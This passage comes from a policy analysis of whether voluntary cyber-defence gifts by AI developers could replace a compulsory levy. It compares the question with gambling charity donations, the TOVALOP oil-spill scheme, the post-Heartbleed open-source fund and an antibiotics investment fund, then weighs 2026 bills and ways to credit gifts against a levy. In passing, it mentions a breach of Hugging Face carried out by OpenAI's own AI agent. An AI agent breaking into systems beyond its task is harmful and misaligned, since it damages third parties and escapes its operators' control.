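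The theory can also be tested against future giving. If the gifts of 2026 were meant to prevent legislation, we should expect developers to renew them while bills are pending and reduce them once the bills fail. If the gifts were a response to danger, they should continue as long as attackers have capable models. OpenAI set a six-month target for its $1 billion, so whether it keeps giving after March 2027 will help show which explanation is right, especially if Congress has lost interest by then.

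### Matching and conditional pledges

Donors can reduce free-riding by making each gift conditional on the others. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, studied a simple rule for buying something with a fixed price, such as a streetlight. Everyone offers whatever amount they like, and the group buys the streetlight if the offers cover its price. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back.

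Under this rule, the 50 companies in the earlier example could each pledge $2,000 towards the $100,000 repair. None would want to withdraw, because the repair would then not go ahead and the company would lose the $10,000 it stood to save. If all 50 pledged nothing, however, no company would have reason to change its decision, since none gains enough to pay for the repair alone. Bagnoli and Lipman exclude this outcome by assuming that people avoid plainly inferior choices and allow for a small chance that others will act unexpectedly. A company would then have reason to make a modest pledge, since it would gain if the project succeeded and get its money back otherwise.

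The rule works because a small cut in one pledge has a large effect. With ordinary gifts, a company that gives $1 less loses only its own share of $1 worth of defence. Bagnoli and Lipman extended the result to several streetlights, but only with repeated rounds of pledges and stronger assumptions about how people reason. They also assumed that everyone knows what the project is worth to everyone else. Without that knowledge, companies may pledge too little, hoping others will cover the difference.

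Cyber defence has no natural fixed price, but donors can create one by paying for whole packages of work. For example, a year of Alpha-Omega's resident engineers would cost about $5.2 million on the earlier estimate. Five donors could each promise $1.04 million on condition that the other four sign. However, the rule allows any split in which no donor pays more than the project is worth to it, so the donors might argue about shares until the opportunity has passed.

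Conditional pledges also can't make developers pay for benefits that go to other people. The five developers in the worked example receive 28% of the benefit. If the pledge fails, the largest developer still gives $1 million, which also benefits the others. The largest total contribution that all five would prefer to that outcome is about $21 million. The other $79 million would have to come from users, taxpayers or a rule requiring developers to pay.

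Matching can bring in some of that money. If a government adds $1 to every $1 a developer gives, the developer pays only 50 cents for each dollar of defence. Unlike cheap credits, a match raises the ratio, because it lowers what the developer pays without lowering the cost to society.

| Case in the worked example | Developer's cost per $1 of defence | Defence funded | Best level | Share of best level |
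|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer gives cash | $1 | $1M | $100M | 1% |
| Credits cost half as much to supply | 50 cents | $4M | $400M | 1% |
| Later sales return half the cost | 50 cents | $4M | $100M | 4% |
| Government matches $1 for $1 | 50 cents | $4M | $100M | 4% |
| Five developers act as one | $1 | $7.84M | $100M | 7.8% |
| Government adds $9 to every $1 | 10 cents | $100M | $100M | 100% |

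A match large enough to reach the best level would leave the government paying $90 million of the $100 million. This is generally true of matching, because a donor that captures 10% of the benefit is willing to pay about 10% of the cost at the margin, and somebody else has to pay the rest.

Donors can also match each other. Faias and colleagues describe Varian's result that two contributors both end up better off when each subsidises the other's gifts. With the right subsidies, they fund the public good at the level that is best for the two of them. The review also covers a more surprising result, that taking money from people who don't give and handing it to someone who does can benefit everyone if the giver spends enough of it on the public good. Kertai and Castro's proposal for $500 million in federal matching credits works somewhat like this, because taxpayers would in effect subsidise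 developers who already give.

Large projects often need an early donor more than a formal match. Andreoni's 2019 review describes a rule of thumb among fundraisers, who collect about 30% of the money for a new building from a few large donors before they announce the campaign. Smaller donors then have less reason to fear that the project will fail and waste their gift. A government grant can have the same effect. For the $100 million plan to rewrite critical software in Rust, the rule would mean raising about $30 million before announcing the campaign.

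No developer programme since 2023 is known to have used a pledge that binds only if others join. The March 2026 gift comes closest, since five corporate groups announced a single sum on the same day and may have paid equal shares. They could have agreed privately that each would give only if the rest did, or the Linux Foundation may have asked all five for its usual price.

The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab also looks like matched funding, with up to £100 million each from the government, OpenAI and Anthropic. But the equal amounts don't establish whether the government's promise of cash led the companies to promise credits, or whether they would have offered the credits anyway.

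## Have voluntary funds replaced compulsory ones in other industries?

Voluntary funds in other industries have sometimes substituted for compulsory ones for years, but none of the four examined here did so permanently. British gambling companies gave to charity for two decades until a levy replaced their donations. Tanker owners and oil companies compensated victims of oil spills for 27 years, until international treaties replaced their schemes. The technology industry's fund for open-source security lasted about six years, and drug companies' fund for new antibiotics still leaves governments to pay for the finished drugs. The tanker schemes came closest to full participation, for reasons that mostly don't apply to AI developers.

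### Gambling donations grew, but a levy replaced them

GambleAware, founded in 2002, was the charity that received most of the British gambling industry's donations for research, prevention and treatment. In 2005, Parliament gave ministers the power to create a levy, but no government used that power for almost 20 years. The regulator, the Gambling Commission, required every licensed company to give something each year but could not set an amount.

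GambleAware asked gambling companies to give at least 0.1% of their gross gambling yield, which is what they keep after paying out winnings. UK Fundraising's *GambleAware received donations & pledges totalling £10.6m* reports that gifts ranged from £7 to £4 million in the first half of the 2021/22 financial year. A £7 gift meets the request only if the company keeps no more than £7,000 a year from gamblers. CARE's *Gambling industry fails to meet target for charity donations* (2019) reports that the industry gave £9.6 million in 2018/19, just short of a £10 million target, and that some firms gave £1.

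Ministers warned that they would consider a levy if companies did not give more, according to the Racing Post's *Industry makes significant increase in donations to GambleAware*. In July 2019, after meetings with the minister responsible, five of the largest companies promised to raise their contributions from 0.1% to 1% of yield over four years. The totals below come from the Gambling Commission's *List of organisations for operator contributions*.

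| Year to March | Voluntary contributions | Share paid in the last three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £25.6M | 65% |
| 2022 | £39.7M | 64% |
| 2023 | £53.6M | 68% |
| 2024 | £58.0M | 50% |
| 2025 | £36.4M | 26% |

By 2023/24 the industry was giving about six times as much as five years earlier. Most of the increase came from a few companies. GambleAware (2022) reported that the four largest supplied 89% of the £34.7 million it received in 2021/22, so all the other companies together gave it less than £4 million.

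The money also arrived unevenly. Charities on the Commission's list received £2.7 million in the first half of 2022/23 and £50.9 million in the second. A charity that pays counsellors every month needs large reserves to cope with that.

Contributions fell by 37% in 2024/25, the last voluntary year. Nearly all of the fall came between January and March 2025, just after the government confirmed that a levy would start in April. In the previous nine months, companies gave only 7% less than a year earlier. The coming levy seems to have crowded out voluntary giving. But the four-year pledge had also expired, and because companies usually gave most at the end of the year, its expiry might have reduced contributions in the same months. Whatever the cause, the industry had promised to keep up its contributions until the levy began, according to UK Parliament's *Statutory gambling levy and stake limit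 for online slots* (2024).

The UK government ended the voluntary system more to secure the independence of the funding than to raise money. In its *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy*, ministers welcomed the growth in donations but wanted to put that independence "beyond absolute doubt". An industry body whose members made up 90% of the sector had offered to extend the 1% rate to all its online members, with 0.4% from land-based casinos. This might have raised £80 million to £90 million if all the members had kept their promise. The levy that ministers first proposed had similar rates and would have raised £90 million to £100 million a year.

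Many researchers and health officials distrusted money from gambling companies. NHS England stopped accepting £1.2 million a year from GambleAware in 2022 because the industry gave the money voluntarily, although GambleAware's board had had no industry members for four years. The Charity Commission looked into a complaint in 2024 and found no evidence that the industry influenced GambleAware's decisions, according to GambleAware (2026).

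The statutory gambling levy started in April 2025. Online companies pay 1.1% of their yield, land-based casinos and betting shops pay 0.5%, and most others pay 0.1% or 0.2%. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*. That was twice as much as the best year of voluntary donations and more than three times as much as the last. Half of the money is for treatment, 30% for prevention and 20% for research. Companies that don't pay can lose their licence, as Public Gaming reported, so the differences between companies that gave a lot and those that gave little have largely gone. Under the voluntary system, an online company with a yield of £100 million would have met GambleAware's request by giving £100,000, and it now owes £1.1 million.

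Despite these totals, charities had a hard first year. The voluntary system ended before the new one was ready to spend the levy, and applicants for prevention grants in England heard the results 13 days before the funding cycle began, according to Focus Gaming News' *Concerns raised over UK gambling levy rollout*. A charity for people with experience of gambling harm called it "needlessly reckless" to make existing organisations compete for funds, SBC News (2026) reported. The government hurriedly set up a fund offering three months of support to charities that had lost out, according to Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026).

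Some services closed or began to charge. Gamban, which makes software that blocks gambling sites, lost its funding in England because it is a limited company. SBC News (2026) reported that Gamban now charges users in England and Scotland for a service that remains free in Wales.

GambleAware had campaigned for a levy, hoping to decide how the money was spent, but ministers gave that role to public bodies and the charity closed in March 2026. Its chief executive, Anna Hargrave, warned MPs that nobody was in charge of the whole system and that patients at risk of suicide could fall between services, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware* (2026). GambleAware spent £8.3 million in its last year trying to keep services stable. Hargrave was defending an organisation that had lost its role, but the government's emergency fund suggests there was a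 real risk of a gap in services.

### Why nearly every tanker owner joined

In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall and spilled its cargo of crude oil. Victims of such a spill could normally get compensation only by showing the shipowner had been negligent. The damage and publicity led the world's tanker owners to set up a voluntary scheme, according to *Our History* by ITOPF, the federation the owners created to run the scheme.

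Seven oil companies signed the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement concerning Liability for Oil Pollution (TOVALOP) in January 1969. Owners who joined promised to clean up after a spill or repay governments that did so, and claimants no longer had to prove fault. The original terms limited an owner's payment to $100 per ton of the ship's size, up to $10 million a spill. In 1971 oil companies added a second layer, CRISTAL, which cargo owners paid for and which could raise the total for one spill to $30 million.

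Participation in TOVALOP grew quickly. The scheme took full effect in October 1969, once it covered half of the world's tanker tonnage, and reached 80% six months later, according to ITOPF. By 1977 it covered 98% of the fleet outside the communist countries, according to *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977). When it ended, it still covered 97% of world tonnage, while CRISTAL covered 80% of bulk oil cargoes, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Hole appears in tanker spill cover*.

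Part of the explanation is that a few oil companies owned many tankers and hired many more, so a shipowner who wanted their business had good reason to join. The agreement also took full effect only after the owners of half the tonnage had signed up. This rule worked like the conditional pledges that economists recommend, because early members did not have to support the scheme alone.

Joining was also fairly cheap. Members paid for their own spills rather than contributing to a shared fund, and could insure themselves through the mutual clubs that already covered most shipowners. They accepted claims without disputing fault, and in exchange their payments were capped. A large spill is hard to hide and usually easy to trace to a ship, so an owner who stayed out could still face lawsuits and bad publicity. According to a UK P&I Club circular, ITOPF also issued certificates to member ships,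 which would have made it easy to check whether a ship was covered.

A compulsory system was also on its way. Governments agreed on a treaty on shipowners' liability in 1969 and one creating an international compensation fund in 1971. Each treaty applied only in countries that had ratified it, and the industry intended its own schemes to fill the gap until most countries had ratified the treaties. By 1977 the liability treaty had displaced TOVALOP in 32 countries. Oil companies and insurers then spent about 18 months negotiating a revised TOVALOP that would closely match the treaty, according to Bessemer Clark's *The Future of TOVALOP*. An owner whose ships called at ports around the world would therefore have faced similar obligations in many of them even without joining TOVALOP.

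The voluntary schemes lost much of their purpose as more countries ratified the treaties. In November 1996, ITOPF's members voted to end TOVALOP the following February, on the same day CRISTAL stopped, according to Gard's *TOVALOP / ITOPF / CRISTAL* (1996). A newer version of the liability treaty, in force since May 1996, had much higher limits, as The Swedish Club's *Rule 33 Membership of ITOPF* explains, so victims in ratifying countries could claim more. Victims in other countries lost the voluntary cover, and an insurer told the Oil & Gas Journal that nobody was sure what would happen to them.

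TOVALOP and CRISTAL are the best evidence that a voluntary scheme can substitute for a compulsory one for a long time. They are weaker evidence that it can do so without any law, because they borrowed much of their design from the treaties and ended once the treaties were widely adopted.

### The fund that followed Heartbleed

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the program that encrypts traffic for millions of web servers. OpenSSL had received only about $2,000 a year in donations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response*. Within weeks, the foundation persuaded a group of technology companies to pay for neglected open-source projects, starting with OpenSSL.

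Each company pledged $100,000 a year for at least three years. Time's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft Plan $3.6M for Open Source Projects After Heartbleed Bug* counted 12 companies. Digital Trends' *Facebook, Microsoft, Google, and peers pledge support for OpenSSL* named 13, which brings the total to $3.9 million. The companies included Cisco, Dell, IBM and Intel. eWeek reported that every contributor also got a seat on the committee that would direct the money.

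After Heartbleed, 13 large companies pledged a total of $1.3 million a year to support neglected software that the internet relied on. Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation called this "a long-term commitment — at least long term in technology scale" in MPR News' *Tech giants pony up cash to help prevent another heartbleed* (2014). The total was far more than OpenSSL had received before, but tiny for companies of that size. If an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year, it would pay for six or seven people to look after all of that software. Thousands of other firms that used the same software pledged nothing.

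It is unclear how much of the $3.9 million the companies paid, or how many renewed their pledges when the three years ended in 2017. The work continued under another name after OpenSSF absorbed the initiative in 2020, but the Linux Foundation had also hoped to stop asking for money after each crisis and to identify the needs of important projects in advance.

Companies made new pledges for open-source security after the Log4j flaw of late 2021, and again in March 2026 after the surge in AI-found flaws. Both rounds were larger than the 2014 round, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft took part in all three, so the field has some dependable donors. But the 2014 pledges did not create a permanent budget large enough to make new appeals unnecessary, and no law has required software companies to pay between crises.

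### Drug companies' fund for antibiotics

Doctors need new antibiotics because bacteria evolve resistance to existing ones. But doctors try to use new antibiotics sparingly to keep them effective, so companies struggle to earn back the cost of development. Resistant infections kill nearly 1.3 million people a year, and poor returns have driven most ordinary venture capital out of the field, according to F4 Fund, an investor directory.

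In 2020, more than 20 drug companies and their partners promised about $1 billion to a new venture fund, the AMR (antimicrobial resistance) Action Fund. It aims to bring two to four new antibiotics to market by 2030, according to Angels Partners. The fund is an investment rather than a gift, because it buys shares in small companies that are testing drugs and could profit if they succeed. However, its backers were putting money into a market that most investors had left.

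Parsers VC's *AMR Action Fund* reports that the fund had backed 11 companies by late 2025. Fundable's *AMR Action Fund* counts 12 investments and lists the fund as lead investor in seven. Founder Lodge's *AMR Action Fund* lists four funding rounds that the fund joined between April 2023 and February 2026, which raised $242 million from all investors combined. Even if the fund had supplied all of that money, it would have used less than a quarter of the $1 billion. Its other investments would add to this amount, but they lack comparable figures. All these figures come from commercial directories, which can be incomplete.

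Governments have still had to pay. The fund can get a drug through clinical trials, but it can't create enough sales to keep the drug on the market afterwards, and a larger private fund would not remove the need for a paying customer. In 2022 the NHS in England began paying a fixed yearly fee for each of two antibiotics, however little doctors used them. The fee, up to £10 million a year per drug, gives companies a reason to develop antibiotics that hospitals will mostly keep in reserve.

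### Which conditions hold for AI developers?

The four cases suggest some conditions that helped voluntary schemes last or grow. But so few hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule, especially as they differ in much more than how companies paid.

| Case | Voluntary period | Sums | Participation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling donations | 2002–2025 | About £10M in 2018/19, £58M at the peak | All had to give, but four companies gave most | Levy of almost £120M in its first year |
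| TOVALOP and CRISTAL | 1969–1997 | Up to $30M a spill at first | 97% of tankers and 80% of cargoes by the end | International treaties |
| Core Infrastructure Initiative | 2014–2020 | $3.9M pledged over three years | 13 companies | Merged into OpenSSF, with no compulsory scheme |
| AMR Action Fund | Since 2020 | About $1bn pledged | More than 20 drug companies | Still investing; governments also pay |

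A voluntary fund is easier to start among AI developers because there are so few of them. Five corporate groups were enough for the March 2026 gift. Similarly, seven oil companies could start TOVALOP, and ministers needed to persuade only five gambling companies to greatly increase GambleAware's income. But a small group can't easily make outsiders pay. Oil companies could refuse to hire tankers outside the scheme, but an AI developer has no similar way to put pressure on a rival that gives nothing.

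AI developers mostly lack shared liability. A tanker owner who joined TOVALOP was agreeing to pay for damage that a court might have made them pay for anyway. When criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital, outsiders often can't tell which company's model they used, and even if they can, the hospital may have no legal claim against the developer. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agent was unusual because everyone knew whose system had done it. If courts or legislators made developers liable for more of the damage, developers would have a much stronger reason to pool money for defence, and their insurers might insist on it.

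The gambling case gives some support to the theory that companies give more when they fear a law. Ministers had the power to impose a levy from 2005, with little apparent effect. Donations rose sharply only after ministers warned that they might use it, and even then the voluntary system did not last. Public concern about gambling was also growing when donations rose, so the threat may not fully explain the increase.

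AI developers face political pressure, but no government is known to have an existing power to charge them for outside defence. British ministers could introduce the gambling levy through regulations, under an act Parliament had passed 20 years earlier. A threat to charge AI developers is less credible if a legislature would first have to pass a new law. The leading gambling companies also promised a larger share, 1% of their yield in money, while Anthropic's announced gifts for 2026 equal 0.4% of its revenue and are nearly all credits.

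Publicity puts pressure on companies that underpay only if there is an agreed amount for them to pay. GambleAware published its donors' names and gifts, so anyone could see who had given £7, and it was clear whether a tanker had a certificate. Small gambling companies still gave little, so publicity was not enough on its own. Even this mild pressure is weak for AI developers, because they have never agreed on a fair share for each company. OpenAI's $1 billion pledge is a partial exception, because it has a stated amount and a deadline.

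The gambling levy also suggests that, whatever the amount, recipients must be able to accept the money without losing the public's trust. This should be a smaller problem for most cyber defence, because a patch works equally well whoever paid for it and a maintainer does not need to judge Anthropic. It is a bigger problem for SecureBio and other groups that assess their donors' models. Gambling companies funded research that could affect how strictly the government regulated them, and neither an independent board nor a clean report from the charity regulator ended the suspicion.

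## Could voluntary giving replace compulsory contributions from AI developers?

Voluntary giving could make a levy on AI developers unnecessary if it raised enough money, continued in bad years, came from most developers, reached the defenders who need it most and left public proof of payment. So far it has not fully met any of these requirements. A levy would not automatically meet them either. None of the main US bills of 2026 would charge developers for outside defence.

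### The record on the five requirements

Voluntary giving comes closest to meeting the need in open-source security, where gifts in 2026 were worth 15% to 73% of a year's need. But cash covered only 6% to 9% of the need, much of which is for wages. The size of the need is also very uncertain. *Patching all security relevant open source software* roughly estimates that fixing the software behind the internet would cost about $1.9 billion, with a plausible range from $31 million, which gifts might cover, to $168 billion, which they would not.

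The leading AI developers' revenue has grown quickly since 2023, so nobody has yet seen how they give in a bad year. Google and Meta cut their support for fact-checkers in 2025, when both were very profitable, so a company may stop giving even when it has plenty of money. OpenAI has not promised to renew its $1 billion after the first six months. A levy would probably be steadier, but one set as a share of revenue would raise less whenever revenue fell.

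OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 99% of the value of the contributions that developers have announced since 2023. Participation looks broader if we count only cash. Five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, all but Meta, contributed to the $12.5 million gift for open-source security in March 2026. Developers outside the Forum, such as xAI and China's DeepSeek, are not known to have joined any of the programmes.

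Voluntary giving has a mixed record of reaching those in greatest need. OpenAI aimed its largest programme at defenders with few resources, but offered them credits they may not have the staff to use. Some needs get little money from anyone. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) and a French AI safety centre consulted researchers and funders in ten countries about research that anticipates misuse of AI, and concluded that current funding falls short of the need.

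Developers' record of voluntary giving is weakest on public proof. Donors or recipients have confirmed payment of only 0.3% of what developers have announced. OpenUK, a British open-source organisation, found a similar problem with paid services that repair open-source code. No vendor publishes how long its members have a fix before everyone else gets it, or what share of findings ever leads to a public fix. Developers could easily meet the requirement for public proof, since they run the models and can count the credits used.

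### The case for relying on gifts

Gifts can start within weeks. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software about six weeks after Anthropic launched it. Britain's gambling levy began 20 years after Parliament first allowed it. If Congress had started work on an AI levy the day Glasswing launched, defenders would probably still be waiting for the money. Developers can also offer access to unreleased models, which even a large public fund can't buy without the developers' agreement.

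Experts who work for developers may choose projects better than officials would. GitHub and Microsoft, for example, knew which six open-source projects were ready for their pilot and had researchers who could check the findings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested. As long as nobody knows which measures work best, it helps to have several donors try different ones. They can also drop a failed project more easily than a public fund whose spending is set by law.

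A badly designed levy could also hurt small companies. A charge of $1 per million output tokens, for example, would add 2.5% to the price of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, which costs $40 per million, but would double the price of a small rival's model that sells for $1. Lawmakers could exempt small firms, but Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that thresholds can distort behaviour. A firm just below the threshold, for instance, might avoid growing past it. They also point out that customers may bear much of a tax through higher prices, in which case a water utility that buys AI tools to defend itself would be partly funding its own grant.

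Few people have argued that voluntary giving should replace a levy altogether, though some oppose AI taxes in general. Writers from the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, doubted in Fortune (2026) that AI requires major changes to the tax system, since its economic effects are still unknown. They were responding to proposals about jobs and resources, so their doubts apply only indirectly to a levy for defence.

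### The case for making developers pay

Faivre and Cen include cyberattacks among the costs that AI companies impose on other people. They argue that recent models have made attacks cheaper and easier, while victims and institutions pay for most of the resulting losses, legal costs and extra security. On this view, developers should contribute because they helped create these costs, whether or not they want to.

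A voluntary system also rewards companies that give nothing, because they have lower costs than their rivals. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) similarly argues that any rules to slow job losses must apply to every company, because a firm that slows down alone loses its market to the others. For defence, companies still gain little by not giving, because the gifts are small relative to revenue. The problem would be much more serious if a few companies tried to close the international gap in pandemic preparedness.

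Credits can't pay for most repairs or equipment. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) lists what it thinks governments should do to prepare society for biological and cyber attacks:

- pay for engineers to work with water utilities, school districts and regional hospitals
- keep spare control equipment for power and water systems
- stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers
- replace old systems that no longer receive security updates
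- enable the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws, each in under seven days

Credits could help with the last item, but the others need cash. The list is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't think its own gifts are enough.

The cost of new equipment has already become a political issue in the UK. In December 2026, eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, urged the world to adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In *Big Tech's Protection Racket* (Davey and Collins, 2026), the leader of the Liberal Democrats and one of the party's MPs compared this appeal to a gangster's demand for protection money. They wrote that many organisations would have to replace old hardware, and that the UK government had admitted it did not know the cost. The comparison is a little unfair, because the encryption standards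 are public and anyone can use them without paying these companies. But the companies were asking other people to spend a lot of money, partly because of what AI models can now do.

Voluntary donors also choose who gets help. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns AI companies against using flaws they find in open-source software as leverage to win contracts. A public fund would have less reason to favour potential customers, though politicians might direct its money to their voters.

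Each side has a reasonable answer to some of these points. Supporters of a levy can accept that gifts are faster, because developers could still give while a legislature debated. A levy would displace at most the gifts that companies now make, very little of which is cash. A public fund could hire the same kind of experts as developers do. Only developers can supply unreleased models, but this can also support compulsion. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the US government has come to depend on Anthropic while being openly at odds with it. A law could require access instead of leaving it to the company.

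Supporters of voluntary giving can answer that a tax doesn't guarantee any money for defence. Faivre and Cen note that a government may spend the revenue on something unrelated unless the law reserves it for a particular purpose.

### What the bills of 2026 would pay for

Several members of Congress have proposed making AI companies pay, mainly to help workers. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill goes furthest, but Roll Call (2026) thought it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Representative Greg Casar proposed a tax on AI tokens (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Senator Mark Kelly's bill would create a trust fund (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026), and Senator Warner's framework would end a tax break (*A Framework for America's AI Future*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would instead make companies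 liable for hacking by their models (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

| Proposal | Who would pay, and how | What it would fund or do | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders, American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | AI companies with over $200M in annual sales, through a one-time tax that gives the government half their stock | Dividends, education, health care and housing | Text released in June |
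| Casar, AI tax | AI companies, through a tax on tokens or revenue | Jobs, if AI causes mass unemployment | Proposed by September 1 |
| Kelly, Make AI Work for Americans Act | Companies that benefit most from AI, through payments to a trust fund | Support for workers, jobseekers and communities | Introduced in September |
| Warner, National Workforce Transition Fund Act | Owners of AI data centres, by losing early tax deductions for equipment for five years | Training and other support for workers | Proposed in July |
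| Hawley and Murphy, liability bill | Operators and developers of AI agents, after a hacking incident | Civil and criminal liability | Introduced by October 1 |

Senator Mark Kelly's earlier plan for an AI Horizon Fund came slightly closer to defence. *Kelly Releases AI for America* describes a federal fund that leading AI companies would pay into. According to the Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI*, which criticised the lack of detail, the money would go to workers and to infrastructure such as energy and water systems. But an upgrade that helps a water system cope with demand from data centres would not necessarily protect it from attackers.

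Other bills deal with security but don't make developers pay outside defenders. Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act would require tests of the most capable models before release and create public databases of risks and incidents. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish risk reports and hire licensed auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The draft would also give the federal centre that tests AI models $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. These measures could make models safer, but a small utility would still have to pay for its own repairs.

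The liability bill might encourage developers to pool money for defence, but it would make them pay only after an attack that someone could trace to their agent.

New AI laws have been slow to pass. As of August 2026, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 as enacted among the federal AI bills it was tracking. A tax might have a better chance than other kinds of regulation. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. They also report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first US tax on data centres' electricity use.

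In October 2026, the UK government announced £130 million of taxpayers' money for AI cyber defence (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). That is roughly $170 million, about seven times all the cash that AI developers are known to have promised outside defenders worldwide since 2023.

### What developers say about paying

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted the idea of taxes on AI, though not for defence. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents ideas for sharing the benefits of AI, which, according to The Next Web (2026), include taxes on automated labour and a public wealth fund that AI companies would help to start. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for taxes on AI companies to help fund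 a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers.

Anthropic's economic framework is more cautious. It lists levies on tokens, computing or revenue among the options if unemployment rises above historical peaks, but does not yet recommend any of them. Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", which is encouraging but costs the company nothing unless a government sets the share.

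OpenAI and Anthropic mainly ask governments to spend more on cyber and societal defence. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments", but this refers to safety rules rather than funding. It calls on policymakers to invest in cyber and biological defence and does not appear to propose that developers pay for it. Anthropic suggests that a common industry fund could pay independent evaluators of AI models, but it proposes no similar fund for utilities or maintainers. These statements would make it awkward for either company to oppose a levy for defence outright, but neither has asked for one.

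### A levy that gives credit for gifts

A government could combine voluntary and compulsory funding by letting developers deduct their gifts from a levy. No current US bill appears to do this for defence. The design could work well, but only if the government valued model credits carefully.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue owes a defence levy of 0.5%, or $100 million. It offers utilities $100 million in credits, valued at its own list price. Each dollar of credits costs 58 cents to supply, which was Anthropic's average in the third quarter of 2026. The table shows the cash the developer would still owe under different rules.

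| Rule for the deduction | Cash owed if utilities use a fifth of the credits | Cash owed if they use all of them |
|---|---|---|
| List price of credits offered | $0 | $0 |
| List price of credits used | $80M | $0 |
| Supply cost of credits used | $88.4M | $42M |
| Supply cost of credits used, up to a quarter of the levy | $88.4M | $75M |

Under the first rule, the developer owes no cash even if utilities use only a fifth of the credits. Those credits would cost it $11.6 million to supply and be worth perhaps $10 million to $17 million to the utilities. The developer would save $88.4 million, and the public fund would have no money for engineers or pumps. The developer could also game the rule by raising its prices, since doubling its list price would let it cancel the levy with half as much use of its models.

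Deducting the supply cost works much better. The developer spends $100 million in total whether it gives cash or credits, so the levy no longer favours credits. The developer might still prefer credits if they brought in future customers. A limit on the deduction, as in the last row, would ensure that at least $75 million arrived in cash. Cash gifts to approved foundations don't have this problem, so they could count in full and without a limit.

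Auditors would need to check how many credits recipients had used and how much those credits cost to supply. The cost is difficult to check because a developer could try to include part of the cost of training its models. The government could avoid this by allowing a fixed deduction of 50 cents for each dollar of credits used, but that would again reward a high list price. A simpler option is to allow no deduction for credits. Developers would then have less reason to offer access, so a separate law might have to require it.

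### Matching, pledges and access

Public matching raises the same problem of valuation. Suppose a developer gives away $100 million in credits, and the government matches the gift by buying another $100 million of them at list price. If recipients use all the credits and supplying them costs 58 cents per dollar, the developer spends $116 million on computing and receives $100 million, for a net cost of $16 million. If supplying them costs 15 cents per dollar, the developer makes a profit of $70 million. The government could avoid this by matching only cash gifts, or by sending its own share to a foundation that pays for repairs. Even then, matching would not compel companies to give.

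Developers could instead publish pledges tied to their revenue. If Anthropic and OpenAI each promised 0.3% of revenue in cash, they would give about $203 million and $68 million a year, respectively, at their latest known revenue rates. The total of roughly $272 million would cover the estimated first-year need in open-source security. To protect defenders in a bad year, the companies could base the pledge on average revenue over three years. If revenue had been steady and then fell by half, the gift would fall by a sixth in the first year.

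A public formula would make it easy to see which developers had underpaid, but any of them could still leave the scheme at any time. A multi-year contract to pay a foundation would be more dependable than an announcement.

Lawmakers could also require developers to provide access to their models, alongside a levy that pays for people and equipment. For example, a developer that considered a model too dangerous for general release might have to give approved defenders early access. This would keep the main advantage of voluntary programmes without letting a company decide alone who gets help. But every extra user increases the risk that someone misuses or steals the model, so the government would have to vet defenders carefully. OpenAI already supports mandatory federal testing of the most capable models before release, and officials could use the testing period to decide which defenders need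 access first.

Lawmakers would also need to choose carefully what a levy is based on. Rep. Greg Casar wants an AI tax to measure both tokens and computing power, so that companies can't avoid it by changing how they count. If the tax covered tokens alone, a developer could halve its bill by redesigning its model so that each token held twice as much text. A levy on revenue would avoid this problem, but tax authorities would have to decide how much of Google's or Microsoft's revenue comes from AI.

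### Can rivals agree on shares?

Competition law in the US and the EU forbids rivals from making agreements that unduly restrict competition. An agreement to give cash to a charity does not normally do that. A formula such as 0.3% of last year's revenue is probably fairly safe too, as long as each company still sets its own prices and decides for itself what to sell.

The legal risk is greater if an agreement involves the companies' products. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on how many free credits to offer water utilities, they would in effect be agreeing on discounts to customers they both want. If they agreed to recover the cost of their gifts by raising prices, that would be price fixing.

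Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for legal protection to work together on safety. Anthropic wants antitrust exemptions for sharing information about biological threats, and legal protection for sharing defensive research. OpenAI wants legal certainty for sharing threat intelligence, testing methods and lessons from incidents. Neither request specifically covers agreements on how much each company should give.

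A foundation could reduce the risk by proposing a cash formula itself and collecting each company's pledge separately, so rivals don't have to discuss their business plans. A compulsory levy would largely avoid the risk because the law would set each company's share.
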